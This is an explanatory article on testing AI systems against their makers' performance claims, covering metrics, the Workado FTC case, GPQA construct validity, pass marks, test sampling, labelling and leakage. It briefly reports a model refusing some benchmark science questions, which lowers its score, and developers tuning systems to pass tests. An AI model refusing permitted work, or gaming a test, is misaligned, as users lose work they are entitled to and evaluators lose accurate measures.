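# Testing AI systems against their claimed performance before deployment

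## Performance claims and the basic measures used to test them

Testing an AI system before deployment means gathering evidence about whether it does what its maker says, before people begin to rely on its outputs. A performance claim is a statement that a system does a stated task to a stated standard, such as detecting a particular disease or type of fraud correctly in a given percentage of cases. A hospital buying software that reads scans, or a state agency buying a fraud detector, usually first learns about the product through such claims. The buyer has to ask what reason there is to believe them, often before it can try the product.

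### Results, extrapolations and promises

Some performance claims report a measured result. For example, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that a set of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, scored roughly 83 percent on average on two groups of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The figure covers those models and those problems. Readers can still reasonably ask whether the testers ran and scored the test properly. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), by NIST staff, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

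Other claims extrapolate a result to conditions that nobody has tested. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate and marketed it for online content in general. In a 2025 case that Workado settled, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the tool's model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. Independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 percent, about the same as guessing.

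A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Applying a benchmark result even to similar questions outside the set is extrapolation. NIST separates accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. A test measures the broader accuracy less precisely, so the confidence interval for it (a range that shows how precisely a test has measured a rate) is wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even though the same data don't show which is better at that kind of question.

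A promise concerns a system that its maker has not yet finished and no one can yet measure, so the buyer can judge only how hard the task is and how the maker has done before. IBM marketed its Watson software as a solution to a wide range of problems in health care, and MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, worked with the company to draw insights from leukaemia patients' records. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the centre cancelled its contracts after years of effort and $62 million, with no results to show.

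A claim such as "detects fraud with 95 percent accuracy" may be a result from last month's test, a prediction about next year's customers or a target in a development plan. Each of these needs different evidence.

### Models, systems and learned behaviour

Makers often quote performance figures for a model when the buyer will be using a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between the two terms was very unclear. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure that connects them), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further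 components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Those further components change what users get. Developers may add document retrieval, filters on inputs and outputs, or tools that let the system act. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), by Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), traces one weakness through several products. A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same weakness may produce a refund policy that does not exist, and a more autonomous system may process the wrong refund. Strong results on a public leaderboard therefore do not guarantee that the model, or anything built on it, is fit for deployment. A test of the model alone could also have missed the problem with AlienChat, an app whose developers a Chinese court convicted of producing obscene material. According to Sun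 and colleagues, the court placed the fault with the system's developers because components outside the model had elicited the material.

Ordinary software ideally comes with a specification. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the next calendar date. Written rules determine the right output for every input, so a single wrong date is a bug. Developers use machine learning when the rules are unknown or too complex to write down, as they are for detecting cancer in radiology images. Training infers rules from examples, and nobody expects those rules to hold every time. A single diagnosis, right or wrong, therefore can't prove whether the model is good. Testers have to run the model on many cases, count the errors and look at which cases they occur in.

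Randomness is not the main reason for this. Most learned models give the same output whenever they receive the same input, as Kästner points out, so running one scan through the model ten times would teach a tester nothing. The tester needs other scans. (Language models are a partial exception, since they can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.)

### Training, validation and test data

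Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. They use training data to set the model's parameters and validation data to guide the choices that training leaves open, such as how complex the model may be or how long to train it. They keep test data out of development and use them only to measure performance, ideally once. Article 3 of the EU AI Act follows the same division and defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. Medical researchers use "validation" differently, with "external validation" meaning a test on data from places or times that played no part in development.

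Keeping training, validation and test data separate guards against overfitting. A flexible enough model can memorize its training examples and be useless on new ones. Validation data also become less reliable with reuse, though more slowly. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the best has partly picked the one that happened to suit those examples. The same thing happens to test data when a team revises a model after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same cases.

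Small mistakes can greatly inflate a score. Kästner reproduces a demonstration by Yang and colleagues that uses 200 artificial examples, each with 10,000 random features and one of two random labels. No valid method should be right more than about half the time. But the program picks the 25 features that best match the labels *before* it sets the test examples aside, and the resulting model scores 76 percent. This is leakage, which means that the system receives information in development or testing that it would not have in real use. A buyer who saw only the 76 percent could not detect it.

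Even with no leakage, a test score measures performance on cases like the ones the developer collected. Applying it to another hospital, with different scanners and patients, is an extrapolation.

### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and PPV

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 cases, of which 10, or 1 percent, are true cases. The numbers here are invented.

| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
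| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right: (9 + 891) / 1,000 = 90 percent.
- Sensitivity, which machine-learning engineers call recall, is the share of true cases that it flags: 9 / 10 = 90 percent.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged: 891 / 990 = 90 percent.
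- Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 9 / 108 = 8.3 percent.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 90 percent accurate, even though eleven of every twelve flags would be false alarms. Only 10 of the 1,000 cases are true ones, so a 10 percent error rate among the other 990 produces 99 false flags, compared with nine correct ones. If 500 of the 1,000 cases were true ones, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, a PPV of 90 percent. A PPV measured where true cases are common therefore does not apply to a population where they are rare.

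A detector that never flags anything is right about all 990 non-cases and wrong about all 10 true cases. Its accuracy is 99 percent, nine points higher than that of the detector that finds nine true cases in ten, but its sensitivity is zero. Google's machine-learning course uses a similar example to warn against relying on accuracy when one outcome is rare. The medical guidance in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) classes accuracy as inadvisable because it can mislead at the thresholds that matter for clinical decisions.

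An accuracy figure needs a baseline for comparison. Kästner suggests calculating what share of the baseline's errors a new model removes. Going from 50 to 75 percent accuracy removes half of the errors, while going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent removes nine-tenths of them, even though accuracy rises by only 0.09 percentage points.

Most detectors give each case a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. A lower threshold catches more true cases and usually raises more false alarms. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on the threshold, so a claim that quotes them without stating it is incomplete. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In cancer screening, a missed case is often worse than an unnecessary follow-up. When a flag is an accusation, a false alarm can do serious harm. Raji and colleagues report that Michigan's MIDAS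 algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and that one of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. Google teaches it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 10 true cases and 990 non-cases in the example above form 9,900 pairs of one true case and one non-case. With an AUROC of 0.9, the true case would score higher in 8,910 of those pairs, ignoring ties.

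The medical guidance recommends AUROC as a measure of how well a model tells true cases from non-cases, but Kästner finds such measures less useful in practice, where some levels of sensitivity or PPV are unacceptable. The two views seem to concern different decisions. AUROC helps a developer choose between two models, but a hospital that will run one model at one threshold needs the counts at that threshold, which it cannot recover from the AUROC.

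Testing systems that write text takes an extra step, since many different answers may be good. Someone has to define a satisfactory answer before testers can count how many the system gives.

### Asking first whether a system works

These measures all address whether an AI system works, a question that many discussions of AI pass over. Raji and colleagues were the first to argue systematically that people should ask this before they ask whether the system is fair, explainable or open to misuse. They reason that a product's benefits and drawbacks can be weighed against each other if it works, but that a product that does not work has no place on the market. They built on Arvind Narayanan's description of some AI products as "snake oil" and on Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", for criticism that accepts marketing claims as true. One of their examples is hiring software, whose auditors mainly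 check whether protected groups are selected at a high enough rate and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions.

The paper's evidence comes from a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies. From more than 800 entries, it kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was claimed to be AI or data-driven and its failure led to the reported harm. These cases show how AI systems fail, but not how often, because the paper selected only failures. It sorts the causes into four groups.

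The first performance claims to consider are those about impossible tasks. No system can infer criminality from a face, because there is no plausible link between the two, yet in 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper claiming to do so. Predictive policing is arguably impossible for a more practical reason. There are no accurate data on when and where crimes occur, only records shaped by what victims report and where police look. Better engineering would not make either task possible. A good score on a test of either one would raise doubts about the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

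Engineering failures are errors of design or implementation, or missing safety features. Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities after data errors had forced its builders to discard two-thirds of their records. In the UK, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams for others. It classed 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the quality of the evidence. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 percent.

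Failures after deployment occur when a system is used in conditions its makers did not plan for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches. When asked what to do during a seizure, a Google search feature returned a list of things *not* to do. Other failures occur when people try to fool a system, for instance with 3D-printed masks. Testers can look for many of these problems before deployment if they use the photographs and questions that real users will supply.

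Communication failures occur when buyers get a false impression of a product. ScaleFactor sold software that was supposed to replace accountants, but former employees said dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. The American Civil Liberties Union, where one of the paper's authors works, used Amazon's face-matching product at its default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon responded that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 percent. However, Amazon had used 80 or 85 percent in its own promotion, and at least one police client said it had not known that the default needed changing.

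Raji and colleagues do not deny that systems that work exactly as claimed can also cause harm, but they argue for checking first whether a system works. These concerns sometimes overlap. They cite facial recognition tools that fail on darker-skinned women, and asking whether such a tool works already involves asking for whom it works. They also dismissed fears of losing control over highly intelligent AI as "extremely premature". That remark looks less defensible now, but the case for checking function first does not depend on it.

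It is harder to define what "working" means. It could mean being fit for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. It could mean meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the product, but that is too broad. Meeting the vendor's own performance claims is easier to test, but the vendor may have chosen a standard too low for the buyer's problem, so a system can pass every test of its claims and still not help the buyer.

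## Turning a claim into a test with a pass mark

A buyer who thinks a vendor has chosen too low a standard can set its own by rewriting the claim before anyone runs a test. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template that describes a measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The claim "Detects fraud with 95 percent accuracy" has a concept and an amount but no population, so a tester would not know which payments to try it on.

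A decision about deployment needs more than this template, because the buyer also has to know what it would use instead and how good is good enough. A testable claim names:

- the system version, with its settings and any components around the model
- the task, and what counts as a correct output
- the population of inputs, meaning the kinds of cases the system will receive
- the other operating conditions, such as who will use the system and where
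- the comparator, which is whatever the buyer would otherwise rely on
- the measure, such as sensitivity at a stated threshold
- the acceptance criterion, or pass mark, that the system must reach

A performance claim should specify the model's version and settings because they can change the result substantially. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model refused some of them, and Anthropic offers an optional fallback that passes refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 93.18 percent with the fallback and 55.56 percent when the testers counted refusals as failures. Both scores are correct but describe different systems, so a buyer needs to know which system it is getting.

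The tester should fix all seven terms before seeing any results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies of evaluation practice, treats design and preparation as separate stages that come before running the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that the choices testers make at every stage, including how to word the prompt, can affect the score. A team that makes these choices after seeing results may unintentionally keep the ones that flatter the system. Companies also choose which results to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) observes that developers now make the case for their models mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they highlight selected benchmarks.

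Sometimes a team has a good reason to change a term later, such as mistakes in the answer key. It should then record the change and test again on new cases.

### Workado's 98 percent

Until June 2024, Workado claimed on its website that its AI Content Detector could predict "with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The company said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. For part of that time, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

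According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2025), however, Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned the model in its product. The company had used RoBERTa-academic-detector, a free model that students in Norway made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Its training data included no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

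*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (2023), a project page by Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the model's accuracy on abstracts as 98.2 percent, almost exactly what Workado advertised, and its sensitivity as 99.7 percent. They tested it on examples it had not been trained on. They also published its much worse results on non-academic text. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written texts was 74.5 percent, and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written ones.

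The 53 percent figure is therefore a sensitivity, although the FTC called it an "accuracy rate" when it announced the case in April 2025. The comparison with guessing holds only for AI-written text. If half of the texts in the students' test were AI-written and both figures come from that test, the model must have left about 96 percent of the human-written texts unflagged, whereas a coin toss would have flagged about half of them. Overall, the detector was probably much better than guessing but still far less than 98 percent accurate.

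The table rewrites the claim. The entries on the right are one reasonable version, and another buyer might fill them in differently.

| Term | What Workado advertised | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System version | "AI Content Detector" | The release on sale on a stated date, at its default threshold |
| Task | Tell whether text is human or AI-generated | Label each whole text as human-written or AI-written |
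| Population of inputs | "Your content" | Marketing copy, blog posts and essays, half by people and half from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard in equal parts |
| Operating conditions | None stated | Customers paste in unedited drafts of 300 words or more |
| Comparator | "A generic AI detector" | An experienced editor judging the same texts |
| Measure | Accuracy | Accuracy, with sensitivity and specificity reported separately |
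| Acceptance criterion | 98.3 percent, presented as already achieved | At least 98 percent accuracy, and more than the editor achieves |

The claim failed on its population of inputs. The task was clear, accuracy was a legitimate measure for an evenly mixed test set, and the students' number was sound for ChatGPT's imitations of research abstracts. But Workado applied that number to other kinds of writing and to other AI programs. Anyone filling in that row would have had to write "marketing copy" and then look for a result on it. According to the FTC, Workado ran no new tests, but it could have rejected its own claim without any, because the nearest published result was 74.5 percent, more than 23 points short.

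The FTC issued its final order on August 21, 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The *Decision and Order*, which will normally last 20 years, bars the company from advertising how well any product detects AI-generated content unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement and keep records of its tests. Those records include its reasons for choosing its measures, the make-up of the test data, any steps to keep training and test data apart, and an explanation of why the test data suit the expected uses, which Workado would have struggled to give for research abstracts.

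Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit the detector to outside testing, and the agency declined. The proposed order described in the FTC's May 2025 *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* would have required the company to post a summary of its evidence on its website, but the final order does not. Customers can be more confident that evidence exists, though they may still not get to see it.

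### Claims about abilities that no test measures directly

Workado's claim concerned something testers can score directly, since a text either came from an AI program or did not. Testers can't score reasoning directly, so they score answers to questions and argue that the answers reflect reasoning. The test's construct validity depends on how good that argument is.

The argument often goes wrong when testers don't define what they are measuring. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of evaluators who ask crowdworkers to label a system's outputs as stereotyping or not, without first defining stereotyping. The evaluators get a percentage, but two workers may have been counting different things.

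*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), proposes three questions to ask about any claim: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The brief separates what a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from constructs, which are abstract qualities such as intelligence. The further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence it needs.

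Their main example is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), the source of the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and people with PhDs get only 65 percent of them right. Some developers cite high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. In the FAR.AI talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a co-author of the framework points out that users may draw different conclusions from the same score. One may expect a model to write a research paper, while another may only want help with high-school homework.

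The brief works through three claims of increasing breadth. The narrowest is that a high-scoring model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this, because the claim is close to a description of the test. The brief also says GPQA shows that scores carry over to other graduate-level assessments, but it gives no figures for this. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the longer paper by the same researchers on which the brief is based, seems right to call that point unverified, since the evidence it reviews includes no comparison with other multiple-choice science tests.

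The broader claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs evidence beyond GPQA, which has no medicine or engineering questions and no open-ended ones.

The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability, and here the brief finds GPQA's support largely missing. Three kinds of evidence would help:

- The questions would have to cover the main parts of reasoning, including kinds that science exams leave out, such as logical puzzles.
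- Models that score well on GPQA would have to score well on other tests of reasoning too.
- The scores would have to separate reasoning from knowledge of the subject and from memorised answers.

None of this means that a high-scoring model can't reason. Other evidence may show that it can, but a GPQA score alone doesn't.

The demand for several kinds of evidence goes back to 1955, when the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, writing about tests of human traits, argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. On this view, a test measures reasoning if its scores rise and fall with the things that a theory connects to reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends this approach for language models but concedes that such a network is hard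 to build for something as complex as reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation still has no explicit network of this kind.

When buyers are deciding whether to use a model for a particular task, it is usually better to test it on that task than to test an abstract ability. For example, a hospital that wants help with diagnosis might look at a model's GPQA score. To rely on the score, it would have to assume that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. Testing the model on diagnoses removes the need for all three assumptions. The hospital could also use an indirect test if someone had shown that the test's scores reliably predict diagnostic accuracy, even if nobody could agree on what the test measures.

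### Choosing the comparator

A score of 80 percent may be excellent or useless, depending on what the buyer would do without the system. The most relevant comparison is usually with current practice, since that is what the system would replace. This also tends to be the hardest comparison to make, because few organisations know how often their own staff are wrong. The buyer may have to score staff decisions on the same test cases.

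A simple rule, such as "flag every claim over $10,000", takes almost no effort to test and can be surprisingly hard to beat. Even "flag nothing" was 99 percent accurate in the example of 1,000 cases with 10 true ones. If a complex system barely improves on a rule like that, the buyer has little reason to pay for it.

Human experts are the right comparator when the vendor claims expert-level performance or when the system would take over an expert's work. The comparison has to be fair, which is hard to achieve. GPQA's creators also gave questions to people who could search the web, partly to check that the test required more than looking things up. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the time limit on those people may have added difficulty that had nothing to do with reasoning. A model that beats people under a time limit might not beat them under their normal working conditions.

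### Setting the pass mark

The acceptance criterion should follow from what errors cost. Suppose a marketing agency receives 1,000 articles a month from freelancers, and 100 of them are AI-written, in breach of contract. Each missed AI-written article costs $200 in rewriting, and each false alarm costs $50 of an editor's time. Without software, the editors catch 40 of the 100 and wrongly suspect 45 of the other 900. A detector catches 53 percent of the AI-written articles and wrongly flags 4 percent of the rest, which is roughly the performance the Workado figures imply. The other numbers are invented.

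| | Misses | False alarms | Monthly cost at $50 per false alarm | Monthly cost at $1,000 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Editors alone | 60 | 45 | $14,250 | $57,000 |
| Detector | 47 | 36 | $11,200 | $45,400 |

At $50 per false alarm, the detector would save the agency $3,050 a month compared with using its editors. A product can fall far short of its advertised accuracy and still be worth using, which is one reason to base the pass mark on the buyer's needs instead of the vendor's claims.

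The agency might decide that changing its process is worthwhile only if it saves at least $4,000 a month. The total cost of errors can then be at most $10,250. At 96 percent specificity, false alarms cost $1,800, which leaves $8,450, enough for 42 misses. The acceptance criterion is therefore a sensitivity of at least 58 percent with a specificity of at least 96 percent, which this detector does not meet.

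The costs per error can be misleading if the buyer forgets how common each kind of case is. Here a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, but raising sensitivity by one percentage point saves only $200 a month, because it catches one more article. Raising specificity by one point saves $450, because it prevents nine false alarms.

Suppose the buyer is a college screening 1,000 essays with the same error rates, and it puts the cost of wrongly accusing a student at $1,000. In this case, shown in the last column of the table, the detector does better than the college's staff, but flagging nothing does better than either. A college that compared the detector only with current practice would have adopted it. At the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of almost 99 percent to beat flagging nothing.

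Nobody knows exactly what a false accusation costs, but the college only has to decide whether it costs more or less than about $294. The detector costs less than flagging nothing only if the cost of a false accusation is below that figure. If the college refuses to trade students' reputations against missed cases, it can instead set a minimum specificity that the detector must meet, however high its sensitivity.

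Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that everyone with a stake in the decision state, before the evaluation, the most risk they would accept. At the college, that group should include students. The researchers add that the same claim and evidence can justify deployment in one setting but not in another. Here, they justify it for the agency, if it accepts a smaller saving, but not for the college.

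### When developers build for the test

The risk of precise criteria is that developers may work on passing the test and neglect everything it leaves out. A company that knew the agency's test set contained text from four AI programs could tune its detector to those four and miss text from a fifth. In the talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner describes the same problem with public leaderboards, where new models score higher but their users notice no improvement. Salaudeen and colleagues compare the problem to teaching to the test.

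This is a serious objection, but vague criteria would not solve the problem. They would let the developer choose a favourable test afterwards, much as Workado chose the result on abstracts and ignored the one on other text. Working towards a test is harmful when a system can pass in ways that don't help its users, but it is not always harmful. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that when new training methods improved results on several benchmarks, they tended to help on new tasks as well.

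Using several measures rules out some of those ways. A detector that flags everything has perfect sensitivity, and one that flags nothing has perfect specificity, but neither can meet a minimum for both. The agency could also set minimums for each kind of article, so that a detector that did poorly on product descriptions could not pass by doing well on blog posts.

Keeping test items hidden prevents developers from tuning a system to them. Hidden items become less useful as they leak or as developers learn from repeated scores, so some testers keep replacing them. IBM's *Beyond the leaderboard* describes the company's LiveXiv benchmark, which tests models every month on charts and tables from new scientific papers. But hiding the items doesn't make up for drawing them from a badly chosen population of inputs. Workado's detector would probably have scored about 98 percent on a hidden set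 of ChatGPT abstracts too.

Criteria tied to outcomes are the hardest to meet without helping anyone. The agency cares about detection because clients reject AI-written articles, so it could require the number of rejections to fall by a set amount. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) similarly argues that static benchmarks and internal demonstrations reveal little about real-world performance, and that evaluation should be continuous. But outcomes arrive late and have other causes. Rejections might fall because the agency hired better freelancers, and it would learn of a bad detector only after clients had complained. The agency would therefore still want a test with a pass mark to decide whether to try the detector, and would then use the number of rejections to decide whether to keep it.

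## Collecting test data that represents the intended use

After the buyer sets the pass mark, someone has to collect the test cases. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a benchmark as a stand-in for all the inputs a system might receive, which nobody could test one by one. The score predicts performance in use only if the examples are representative and the developer has not trained the system on them.

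A buyer's own test set has to meet the same two conditions. Suppose a hospital wants to test software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and 200 of them, or 1 percent, show a collapsed lung. (All figures for this hospital are invented.)

### Drawing the sample

The hospital should start by listing the situations in which the software will be used: the kinds of patients, the X-ray machines, the ways staff take the images and the other conditions that look like a collapsed lung. Staff who take the X-rays know details that a developer might miss. For example, they usually take the image from behind when a patient can stand, but from the front when the patient is too ill to move. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) warn that software may associate severe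 disease with the front view instead of with signs in the lungs.

The hospital should then draw X-rays at random from all those it took in a recent year. A ready-made collection is easier to get but may not resemble everyday work. Images from published papers, for instance, probably include more of the unusual or severe cases.

A random sample of 2,000 X-rays would contain only about 20 collapsed lungs, too few to measure sensitivity well. The hospital can oversample them by taking all 200 from the year, plus a random 1,000 of the other 19,800 X-rays. Suppose the software flags 180 of the 200 and 50 of the 1,000. Its sensitivity is 90 percent and its specificity is 95 percent, and both are fair estimates for the whole year. But its PPV in the test set is 180 / 230 = 78 percent, which is far higher than it would be in use, because only 1 percent of the hospital's X-rays show a collapsed lung.

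Reweighting corrects this. Each of the 1,000 X-rays stands for 19.8 from the full year, so the 50 false alarms stand for 990. The PPV is therefore 180 / (180 + 990), or about 15 percent. The hospital can oversample rare situations, such as X-rays from an old portable machine, in the same way if it knows how common each one is.

Reweighting also multiplies labeling mistakes. If one of the 1,000 X-rays shows a collapsed lung that everyone missed, it stands for about 20 missed cases a year. The hospital should therefore check the labels on the supposedly clear X-rays as carefully as those on the others.

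### Labelling by a written rule

Hospitals already have one set of labels, the diagnosis codes in patients' records, but these are often wrong. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide to using hospital data, explains that coders typically assign the codes for billing after the patient has left. The codes can omit a condition, overstate it or record one that doctors only considered.

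It is better to define each condition with a written rule. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* used laboratory results to define seven conditions, including anaemia and acute kidney injury, at four levels of severity. The X-ray hospital could count a lung as collapsed if a same-day CT scan shows it or, when there is no scan, if two of three radiologists mark it independently. The labellers should not see the software's output first, because it might sway them.

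The hospital should also measure how often its labellers agree, though the raw percentage can mislead. Two radiologists who each marked a random 10 percent of X-rays would agree on 82 percent of them, because both would leave most unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two radiologists actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44.

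Low agreement between labellers often means that the labelling rule is unclear. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, gave two outside coders written instructions for judging how AI developers and researchers report their tests. On 29 documents, the coders' kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, depending on the question. A single coder who repeated the work reached 0.84. The two coders disagreed mostly about when a question applied to a document, and less about the document's content. A labelling rule for X-rays would similarly need to cover lungs that surgeons have already treated.

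High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, since two people can make the same mistake. Someone still has to investigate hard cases. In OpenAI's audit of a programming benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each suspect task. They formed their own views before consulting an automated analysis, and referred disagreements for further review.

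### How wrong labels change a score

A system that gives only right answers is marked wrong wherever a test label is wrong. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, it scores 95 percent and cannot meet a pass mark of 98 percent. With the same labels, a system that is 95 percent accurate scores about 90.5 percent, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'.

Label errors can have a much worse effect on measured sensitivity when true cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a random 5 percent of each kind are labeled wrongly. The labels then mark 590 X-rays as collapsed lungs, 95 correctly and 495 by mistake. A perfect system flags the 100 real cases, of which 95 are labeled as collapsed lungs. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 95 / 590, or 16 percent, and a hospital that trusted the labels would reject it.

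Real label errors are rarely random, so a system that repeats them can also score better than it should. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. Among the 10 percent of people each model scored highest, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26 percent fewer people with diabetes, 23 percent fewer with poor kidney function and 29 percent fewer with anaemia. Testing against recorded diagnoses could have hidden this gap, because it would have counted undiagnosed patients as healthy.

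In programming benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of automatic checks on the code a model writes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model did not solve them consistently. It found that 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their checks or descriptions. Some checks required a function name that the description never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could score at most about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

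OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after its own audit estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Leading models were passing 80.3 percent of the public tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some checks tested so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The faults probably raised some scores and lowered others, and nobody could tell the net effect from the total score.

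### Recording what the test set leaves out

Test sets often omit the hardest cases. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental software, found that nearly all the studies it covered discarded poor-quality images, which made the tests easier than routine practice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

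Suppose the hospital discards the blurriest 8 percent of its X-rays from its test data. If the software is 95 percent accurate on the rest and 60 percent accurate on the blurred ones, its measured accuracy will be 95 percent, but its accuracy in use will be about 92 percent. Leaving out the blurred X-rays is fair only if staff will also keep such X-rays away from the software after deployment.

The hospital should record how many X-rays it drew, how many it excluded and why, along with the labelling rule and the level of agreement. Two standard documents can hold much of this. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a model's intended uses and its results for different groups of people.

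### Leakage between development and testing

Leakage has damaged a good deal of published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers reporting errors in machine-learning research. The papers covered 17 fields, from medicine to computer security, and leakage appeared in every field, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields.

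These totals do not show how common leakage is, because the list includes only papers that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined the text of studies and not their code. They also use "leakage" more broadly than usual, to include test sets drawn from the wrong population. An affected study's conclusion may still be right, but its evidence is weaker than it looked.

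The simplest form occurs when the same patient appears in both the training and the test data. Two images of one person share anatomy and often equipment, so the second is not a new case. Hou, He and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *MalariaNet*, using a public collection of 27,558 blood-cell images from about 200 patient slides. Their malaria detector was 97.1 percent accurate when they split the cells at random and 95.6 percent accurate when they kept each slide's cells together. That gap is within the variation between training runs, but all eight models they tested were less accurate when each slide's cells were kept together.

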